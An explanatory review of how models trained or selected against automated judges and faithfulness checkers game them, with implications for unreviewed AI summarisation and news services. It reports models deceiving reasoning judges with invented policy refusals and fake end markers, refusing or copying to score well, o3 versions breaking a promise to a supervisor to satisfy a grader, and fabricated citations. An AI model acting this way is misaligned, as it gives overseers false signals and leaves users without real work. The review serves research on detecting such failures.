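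About 400 steps into training, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate set of questions began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, compared with 5.3% for the original model. However, only 6.7% of the answers contained the correct answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% before training. The fixed sample is therefore better evidence than the climb to 95% that the gain was false.

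The trained model had learned to use headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". GPT-4o's errors were highly repeatable. When Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, it marked between 32% and 34% of them correct each time, so repeated scoring would not have revealed the problem.

To test the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from several models without changing their content, then judged them again. Scores for the models that had not learned the trick rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 points when a newer model did the restructuring. The model that had learned the trick usually gained little or lost points. These results suggest that formatting influenced GPT-4o, provided the rewriting models did not correct any answers, but they do not show that formatting alone could raise a score from 5% to 95%.

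Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a few lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and did not see the failure again in many later runs. The simpler instructions may have helped, but the failure had appeared in only one of 16 runs before the change. If it still occurred at that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would fall below 5% only after 47 runs.

### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

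Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found that a stronger judge can prevent some failures while leaving others in place (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and the judge marked each item as met or not met.

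The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping the other training settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

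| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credit the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Reached 0.316 at the end |

When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training with the strong judge prevented this decline and most of the false credit.

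Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a rubric item, only implied what the item required, or made a related but different claim. For example, if a rubric asked a summary to report that a drug worked in patients under 50, a judge might give credit to one that left out the age limit.

The weak judge's scores did not show when to stop training, because they kept rising until the end or close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more useful signal in the trained model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric required. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score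 peaked.

Even with the strong judge, the rubrics themselves had a problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it judged without them.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but worsened by 0.85 points in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward a long answer that covered every item and added false claims the rubric did not mention.

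The stronger judge reduced the damage. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points on medical questions, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 points on science questions, compared with 1.65. But the strong judge's rising scores were almost correct, so an operator would have found the remaining decline harder to notice.

The HealthBench result may not reflect all of this decline either, because its rubrics also give most of their weight to what an answer includes. No humans rated overall quality in the experiment, so the panel's preference for the original answers could be due to errors that its three models share. Each setting had only one training run.

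### When a stronger judge hides the failure

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure with judges that reason at length before giving a score. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a gold judge to stand in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score well with those judges.

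With judges that gave a score immediately, the generators eventually got near-perfect scores from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for KL distance prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on those scores alone, a stronger judge seemed to have solved the problem of over-optimisation.

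The researchers found that one of these generators, a small Llama model, had learned to deceive the judges. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy it had made up. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers checked more than 100 examples by hand and saw the same strategy consistently.

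The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's output to that of a baseline model 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. Even after the researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the trick, that judge failed to detect it.

The gold judge therefore missed the failure when the model was tuned to reasoning judges, whereas falling gold scores had at least revealed it with simpler judges. A person reading a few outputs would have noticed at once that the model was refusing to write the essay. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are no longer among the strongest judges, and newer ones might catch this trick. The other generators in the experiment did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

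The usual check on a judge, which measures its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary outputs, would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, but training against it led to falling gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, and training against it produced the deceptive model.

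### Learning to side with the grader

A generator that has learned one judge's weaknesses may lose its advantage when the operator changes the judge. But training could also teach the generator a broader habit of working out what a grader rewards and doing that, and changing the judge might then help much less.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in OpenAI's o3. They used four versions saved during a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. To compare the grader's influence with other people's, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what each party wanted.

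In one experiment, some copies learned from documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which meant it could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
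|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preference far more closely, even though the leadership's preference was always the opposite. It had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before learning from any of the documents. Documents that described a grader rewarding honesty made it behave well, but this seems to have depended on what the grader rewarded.

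Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

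Models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests also responded more to the grader's supposed preferences. For one style choice, switching the option the grader supposedly preferred changed the original GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. The same comparison with Kimi K2.5 gave a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

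The percentages come from coding tasks and from intermediate versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they do not describe the released model or a summariser. If a summariser acquired the same habit, it might check its claims more carefully when its prompt mentioned a test for accuracy. An operator could look for this by removing any mention of scoring from some prompts and having people compare the summaries.

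## What does over-optimisation do to summaries?

A good summary makes only claims that the source supports, covers what matters, and is short and readable. Most automated scorers measure only some of these qualities, and optimising hard for a scorer's output tends to worsen the qualities it doesn't measure.

Suppose a report finds that a drug reduced symptoms in patients under 50 but gave a tenth of them headaches. A scorer that checked only whether the report supports the summary would give full marks to "The report describes a trial of a drug", which is short and readable but tells subscribers almost nothing. It would also give full marks to a copy of the report's first paragraph, whatever that paragraph leaves out. A scorer that checked only coverage would give full marks to a summary that lists every finding, though that summary would be hardly shorter than the report.

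### Word overlap and learned scorers

For years, researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes an experiment that trained a model to maximise one version of this score, ROUGE-L, on news articles. Human raters then marked the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

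| Training objective | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human summaries | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Maximise ROUGE-L | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-L score and the worst ratings. Its summary of a motor-racing story ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." Those three words appear in the reference, so they raised the score despite being an unfinished sentence. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that summaries from models trained this way often started sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. Combining the two objectives solved the readability problem but raised ROUGE-L by less.

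*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) replaced ROUGE with a scorer trained on people's choices between summaries. Optimising against this scorer at first improved the summaries, as judged by people, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the scorer's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimising ROUGE instead made quality peak sooner and at a lower level.

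Later language models have the same problem. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, studied four open-weight models trained against learned scorers, on tasks that included summarising Reddit posts. They describe the typical signs of over-optimisation as repetition, excessive caution and text that is well formed but less relevant to the prompt.

### How a faithfulness checker works

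A faithfulness checker is a model that estimates whether a source supports a claim. A typical pipeline splits the summary into sentences and gives each one to the checker along with the source. The checker returns a probability, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. The faithfulness score is the share of supported sentences, so four supported sentences out of five give a score of 0.8.

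If the source is long, the pipeline divides it into chunks, checks the sentence against each one, and keeps the highest probability. A true sentence that combines facts from two chunks may fail because neither chunk supports all of it.

Checkers also make ordinary mistakes. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared the checker they used for training with human labels and found a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the checker accepts supported sentences and how often it rejects unsupported ones.

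Even a perfect checker examines only the sentences in the summary. It can't penalise a missing finding, so a generator can raise its score by leaving out anything that might be wrong.

### Fewer details, fewer errors

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the summary followed from (was entailed by) the article. A KL penalty discouraged the models from moving too far from the original model.

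With the largest model and the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. The average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens, and overlap with the reference summaries also fell.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from a more strongly penalised run, in which the classifier's decision had changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and a later version mentioned only the arrests. In another 13, the model replaced a specific detail with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

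Even so, people preferred the results. On 100 articles, human raters judged the summary fully supported 56.6% of the time, up from 27.3%, and they also gave higher ratings for covering the important points and for conciseness. The original model had often invented names and numbers, so removing details often improved the summary. These summaries were also only one sentence long, which left little room to omit a major finding.

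Human raters were much stricter than the classifier, which had accepted nearly 95% of the summaries. Many of the remaining errors were small additions that the article did not support. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

The smallest model learned to write summaries half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues consider reward hacking. They suggest that larger models are better at scoring well on the classifier while still doing the rest of the task.

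### When copying pays

Pham and colleagues studied a task in which a model writes long answers to questions, using passages retrieved by a search system. The task is closely related to summarisation because the model has to condense source material without adding unsupported claims, but here the question determines which material is relevant.

A sentence counted as copied if at least half its words were part of a run of five or more words taken directly from the passages, and as the model's own otherwise. On the ASQA question set, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5 9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human annotators found a similar gap on another dataset, with errors in 12.2% of original sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

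The faithfulness score can therefore rise without the model's own writing becoming more reliable. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for the model's own sentences, the score is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In the ASQA figures, the model's own sentences score 0.847 (s_a) and copied sentences score 0.958 (s_c). An answer with 30% of its sentences copied would therefore score about 0.88, and one with 70% copied would score about 0.92, although the model's own sentences are equally reliable in both.

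Selecting the highest-scoring output also increases copying. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from an untrained model, the share of copied words rose for every model and question set they tested. If the summarising service replaced its judge with a faithfulness checker, its best-of-eight step would probably increase copying too.

Training had a much larger effect. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 9B on ASQA before and after training with several methods. "Empty" is the share of the model's own supported sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Exact match" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

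| Training | Score | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

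GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training with it produced a nearly perfect score but much worse answers. Afterwards, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, and many of the expected facts had disappeared.

A second checker, not used in training, did not reveal the problem. It accepted 82.5% of the model's own sentences before training and 96.1% afterwards, because the few such sentences that remained were mostly well supported. Unlike the judges in the previous section, which trained models fooled with wrong answers, the checkers here could be right about every sentence and the score would still be a poor measure of the whole answer.

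### Why penalties moved the problem

The KL penalty kept the amount of copying about the same, but the answers became shorter and had less content. The model's refusal rate also more than doubled.

The copy penalty subtracted points in proportion to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set it just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than an original one. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Refusing is a safe way to score well because a refusal copies nothing and contains little that the checker can reject.

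DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the higher-scoring one, also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs with nearly equal amounts of copying, the model's copying still rose, but only to 44.9%.

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, was a more extreme case. After GRPO training, it answered questions with sentences such as "A film was made." Its faithfulness score reached 99.8, with only 4.6% of words copied and no refusals, but its exact match was 0.5%. An operator who monitored only copying and refusals would have seen an apparent improvement.

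### Giving credit to individual sentences

GRPO adds to the difficulty by giving every word in an answer the same credit. Suppose two answers each have two good original sentences that are supported. The first also has a copied sentence that is supported, and the second has an unsupported claim. The first scores 1 and the second 0.67, so training makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two good sentences less likely.

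To fix this, Pham and colleagues developed Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise, its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The credit is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.58 when p is 0.75, and 1 when p is 1. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight answers to that question. In the example above, if all four good sentences earned full credit, they would become more likely, and the copied and unsupported sentences would become less likely.

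The researchers tested the method on four models and five question sets, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations, a smaller share of the model's own sentences were unsupported (a median fall of 38%), and each answer contained more supported original sentences (a median rise of 46%). Copying, empty sentences and refusals were also less common than with the untrained model in every combination.

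Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. On 250 questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, they found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. There is weaker evidence that readers would prefer the new answers. Annotators preferred the new method's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. This difference could be due to chance. Two AI judges rated the two models' answers about equally.

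The old faithfulness score would have been a poor way to choose between the training methods. It averaged 92.7 after GRPO with a KL penalty and 90.6 after the new method, but both AI judges preferred the new method's answers about 56% of the time.

The method has limits that matter for summaries. It counts a close paraphrase as original writing, and the model became less likely to refuse even when the passages did not contain the answer. The test for empty sentences needs a question, which a summary usually lacks, so an operator would need a substitute, such as the report's title. The method doesn't directly reward covering the most important points. The trained model's answers covered 46.8% of the reference answers' content, only slightly more than the untrained models' 45.0%.

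### When an average hides the decline

An operator might hope to avoid these failures by scoring several qualities and averaging them. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, show how the average can rise while the claims become less trustworthy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search medical documents, list its evidence with citations, and answer a question. In one version, training rewarded only the correct final answer. GPT-5.5 then rated the responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities, with higher ratings always better:

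| Quality | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 |

The model's explanations got worse even as its answers improved. The share of claims that had no citation, or whose citation did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A measure of how well the claims matched those that physicians considered important fell from 65.1 to 58.7. Over the same period, the share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 69.6% to 74.6%.

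Chen and colleagues suggest that the model answered from memory and then added plausible evidence. To test this, they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version trained to rely on its evidence.

That version got credit for a correct answer only if the citation for each claim supported it with a probability above 0.7. It also received smaller rewards for stronger support and relevant searches, and a penalty for searching too much. Unsupported or uncited claims fell to 4.7%, the match with physicians' claims rose to 82.6, and accuracy was 75.1%. When the researchers kept the reward for support but removed the all-or-nothing condition, the rate of unsupported or uncited claims was 12.8%.

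The model was not trained on the average, so this experiment shows how an average can conceal a decline, but not what happens when a pipeline optimises the average. The OpenAI summariser described earlier has a similar weakness, because good results on some scorers can compensate for a failure on another. A service could instead require every claim in a summary to pass a support check, whatever the summary's average score, though this would not catch a summary that left out an important finding.

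### Missing facts

Omissions are especially hard for judges to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 50% expected from guessing. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79–94% for added or altered facts but only 50–63% for omissions.

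Because of this gap, a judge is more likely to penalise a draft that includes a difficult finding but gets a detail wrong than one that leaves the finding out. A pipeline that uses such a judge to select or revise drafts may therefore favour summaries that omit difficult findings. Fox and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the kinds of error their judges missed.

Asking the judge to list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note helped. The best single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. A more compute-intensive procedure, which checked each fact separately, flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. If 30 of 100 summaries lacked an important fact, the single prompt would catch about 11, miss 19 and wrongly flag about four others. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note still appeared in another, although such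 a summary has lost less.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, changed the source instead. They replaced one fact with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary mentions the original fact than if it omits it.

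Given a complete summary and one with an omission, the method gave the incomplete one the higher omission score 76–83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so 64% of the time. However, just rewording the source also changed the probabilities, and adjusting for this lowered the new method's figure to 59–62%. The new method also requires someone to choose which facts to test.

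Past human summaries can help determine what a new summary should include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a model to predict which sentences from patients' records clinicians would include in a summary, then used it to flag likely sentences that an AI summary had missed. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary from the model's suggestions, compared with 3.3 from those of a pipeline of language models. An omission counted if either of two clinicians confirmed it.

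Rewarding coverage directly can cause the opposite problem. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summariser for how well hidden parts of the original can be reconstructed from its summary, and penalises length because this reward alone could favour very long summaries. A reward for usefulness can also distort coverage. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model summarised information about users from several sources. When the reward was the probability that another model assigned to the correct prediction about a user, the summaries concentrated on the user's activities and left out most of the other sources.

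Some optimised summarisers don't fail in an obvious way. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries from models rewarded for staying on topic and found no excessive repetition of topic words. A length penalty seemed to help prevent this. The researchers checked only for this way of exploiting the reward, so the summaries could still have had other faults.

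### Signs an operator can measure

An operator can detect many of these failures by comparing optimised summaries with the original generator's summaries of the same reports:

| Sign | What to measure | Example of a change after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Share of words in runs of at least five taken from the source | 38.8% to 72.8% |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 to 14 |
| Empty sentences | Share of supported sentences the checker would accept from the question or title alone | 21.5% to 67.4% |
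| Refusals | Share of outputs that decline the task | 6.1% to 64.5% |
| Omissions | Share of important source facts missing from the summary | Match with physicians' claims fell from 65.1 to 58.7 |

Pham and colleagues treated it as a warning if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 percentage points, or if length fell by more than 15%. A publisher could start with those limits but would need a large enough sample, because three extra refusals in 100 reports could easily be chance.

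A change in one of these measures isn't always harmful. The BBC summaries became shorter and better, and a service that publishes official guidance may want some sentences copied exactly. A person should therefore read some of the affected summaries before deciding whether to undo the optimisation.

The measures need to appear separately, since an average could hide a sharp change in one of them. They should also cover the summaries the service would publish, because choosing the best of eight drafts can increase copying even if training has not.

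## What are the risks of publishing without review?

An editor who reads each summary before it goes out can catch errors that the judge missed. Without an editor, no one sees an error that passes the gate until it reaches subscribers.

Some news outlets already publish this way. The Reuters Institute feature *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes several that built their workflow around AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists about 30 such outlets worldwide.

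### How automated outlets work

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, is the closest match to the summarising service. Every morning, two agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models gather news independently, and automated checks filter it. The system then chooses and writes stories under a public charter. Separate AI verifiers fact-check the stories and block any that seem wrong. Emilio Salmeri, the software developer who publishes the site, sets the rules but does not select, review or approve stories before they appear.

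The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, information about drug doses, and content that makes minors identifiable. These rules reduce the harm from errors that the verifiers miss, because a false sentence about a food festival matters less than one about a defendant.

Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that the site has published four corrections, including one that involved a misinterpreted fact-check. This small count is not enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the number of stories published and the number of errors that nobody reported.

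Moj Kraj, in Croatia, covers more than 124 localities using over 2,000 sources. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores drafts on factors that include neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 daily drafts score high enough to be published. Rejecting 75 drafts at random would leave the share of wrong stories unchanged, so the threshold helps only if wrong stories fail it more often than sound ones, and a neutral tone is no evidence that a date or a name is right.

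Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automates only routine items, which it assembles from other outlets' RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles). For town hall meetings, according to TWiT's *Building an AI-Driven Local Newspaper*, software transcribes the meeting live and an Anthropic model turns the transcript into an article. The founder, Nicholas De Leon, then edits every draft and checks its names and facts. The AI services cost him about $40 a month.

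De Leon says the meeting drafts are about 90% ready for publication, which is a good result for a cheap system, but he still finds things to change. Nobody checks the routine items in the same way, and an aggregator can repeat any mistake in its source feeds.

Publishing without review is appealing partly because it is fast. RuntimeWire, a US technology site, published a story about an OpenAI security disclosure roughly six minutes after its founder, Ryan Merket, fed in a transcript from the conference where OpenAI made it. Merket decided the disclosure was newsworthy, and his name is on every story. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes him as saying he moved fast because reporters in the audience were trying to publish first. RuntimeWire beat *Wired* by more than three hours, a lead that a careful human edit would have shortened.

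Other publishers have a person review AI output before publication. The editor-in-chief of Montreal's *Journal Métro* verifies every AI draft, and some Norwegian newsrooms also have people check each item. The European publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain of agents for routine news, and Aspen Digital reports that a human editor makes the final decision.

The accuracy of the automated outlets remains unknown. Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute feature does not independently audit them, and much of the information about their safeguards comes from their operators.

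### How retrying weakens a gate

A useful gate can lose much of its value. Suppose an outlet drafts 100 stories a day, 10 of them seriously wrong, and its gate passes 30% of the sound stories and 10% of the wrong ones. If each story gets one try, the outlet publishes 27 sound stories and one wrong one. The error rate falls from 10% of drafts to 3.6% of published stories, but the outlet discards 63 sound stories.

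To publish more, the operator has the generator reword each rejected story and submit it again. Assume that the tries are independent and that rewriting neither repairs nor adds errors, so a story that misreads its source still misreads it in the new wording. If the outlet allows k tries, the share of published stories that are wrong is

$$\frac{10\,(1-0.9^k)}{10\,(1-0.9^k) + 90\,(1-0.7^k)}$$

| Tries allowed | Sound stories published | Wrong stories published | Share wrong | Share wrong among those that pass on the last try |
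|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 59.1 | 2.7 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 87.5 | 6.5 | 6.9% | 26% |
| No limit | 90 | 10 | 10% | – |

With no limit on the number of tries, every story eventually passes and the gate has no effect. Long before that, late passes become much less reliable, as with the programming problems described earlier. About a quarter of the stories that pass on the tenth try are wrong. The operator would see output rise from 28 stories to 94, all with passing scores.

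Retrying can still be worthwhile if errors do little harm. A fifth try would add about 6.5 sound stories and 0.66 wrong ones, or just under ten sound stories for each error. An operator who thinks one serious error outweighs ten sound stories should stop after four tries.

This result depends on both assumptions. If a reworded story is similar enough to the original that the judge gives it the same verdict, extra tries change little. The share of wrong stories could also fall if rewriting repairs errors, as it sometimes does when the feedback is exact.

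The result is worse if the generator also engages in reward hacking, using the judge's comments to make a wrong story more convincing without correcting it. Suppose this doubles a wrong story's chance of passing, from 10% to 20%, on every try after the first, while sound stories pass as often as before. With three tries, the pipeline would then publish 4.2 wrong stories instead of the 2.7 that result from an imperfect gate and repeated tries alone, and the share of published stories that are wrong would rise from 4.4% to 6.7%.

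### Why unattended errors do more damage

Prism News, a US site that says it covers 84 counties, says that AI writes and publishes all its stories without human input, although its parent company says that people supervise its operations as a whole. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* describes two errors in the site's coverage of Gallup, a small city in New Mexico. While the city was recovering from floods, Prism reported that they had killed a resident, but the death had happened in a different flood in another year. Prism also reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at a Walmart, but that robbery took place in 2020.

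A human reporter could make either mistake, but automation changes how far it spreads, how soon anyone notices it and what happens to it afterwards.

#### One flaw, many items

A single fault in a prompt, a data feed or a judge can affect everything a pipeline publishes, and that can reach many readers. Patch, a US local-news company, has activated AI newsletters in 14,000 communities and has nearly a million subscribers to them, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2026). Its system starts a newsletter for a town as soon as one person signs up.

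If a service of that size gets 1% of its newsletters wrong through unrelated mistakes, about 140 are wrong on a typical day. If instead a shared fault ruins every newsletter on one day in a hundred, the average is still 140 a day, but 99 days have no bad newsletters and one day has 14,000.

A fault shared by the whole batch is easier to catch than unrelated mistakes, provided somebody looks. Reading one newsletter on the day it occurs would reveal it, whereas reading 20 would give only an 18% chance of finding one of the unrelated mistakes. An unattended service skips this quick check and sends the whole batch with the fault in it.

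#### No independent signal

An editor's corrections measure quality independently of the automated judge. De Leon can say that his meeting drafts are 90% ready because he edits them. An operator who never reads the drafts sees mainly scores and pass rates, which the pipeline is optimising.

Adding AI verifiers helps less if they make some of the same errors as the judge. Audience figures are independent of the judge, but they measure interest rather than accuracy. For example, Prism's false robbery story got about 250 shares on Facebook.

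Reader complaints are more useful, but they reveal only some kinds of error. Gallup's police chief could tell that the robbery report was wrong because she knew what crimes had occurred. A subscriber who reads only a summary of a report has no way of knowing that the summary left out a side effect. Judges are also worst at detecting omissions, so neither source of feedback is likely to expose them.

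#### Slow correction

Even outlets with editors can be slow to correct AI errors. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases, *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication *Press Gazette*. *The New York Times* took more than two weeks to correct a quotation attributed to a Canadian politician that was really an AI tool's summary of his views. *Science* discovered only after three months that it had published an article by someone who impersonated a real journalist and had apparently used AI to write it.

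Without an editor, the outlet relies more on outsiders to notice errors. Redazione Zero promises to respond to complaints within 48 hours, but an error can stay online indefinitely if nobody complains.

Slow correction also lets errors pile up. In the retry example, an outlet that allows one try publishes one wrong story a day. If each error takes two weeks to find, about 14 uncorrected errors are online at any time. If the outlet allows ten tries, the number is about 91.

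#### Published text becomes a source

On 25 June 2026, a site called The Editorial published an article claiming that a media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers, replaced much of their staff with AI and driven them out of business. Many people shared the story on social media before BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) reported that it was false.

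A blogger believed the story and repeated it in a post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, which drew lessons from it about local news. The blogger later added a prominent correction saying that the story seemed to come from a fully AI-generated newsroom, but left the original post below it. An agent that retrieved only the headline or a passage from the middle could still take the story as fact.

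A faithfulness checker does not catch false stories, because a summary can accurately report a false source. A rule that requires two sources will also pass an invented story if five sites have copied it. Redazione Zero's two news-gathering agents work independently, but both could find copies of the same false report.

Human editors also sometimes treat earlier publication as evidence of credibility. *Policy Options*, a Canadian magazine, accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian outlets had already published him. Its editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". An automated newsroom that treats earlier publication as evidence would make the same error in every story it checks.

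Prism then published an article about Gallup officials' warnings that AI news was spreading misinformation about the floods. The article drew on reporting about Prism's own errors but did not identify Prism as the outlet the officials meant.

### Automated papers and automated reviewers

Research papers could go through a similar loop, with one model writing them and another deciding which to accept. *BadScientist* (2025) tested this by having an AI system write papers about experiments that never took place. The system used tactics such as reporting implausibly large improvements and choosing weak methods for comparison. In the worst case, the AI reviewers accepted about four in five of these papers.

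The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A gate based only on the score would discard those warnings. The summarising service would lose a warning in the same way if its judge's output included "the age limit is missing" alongside a score of 0.88.

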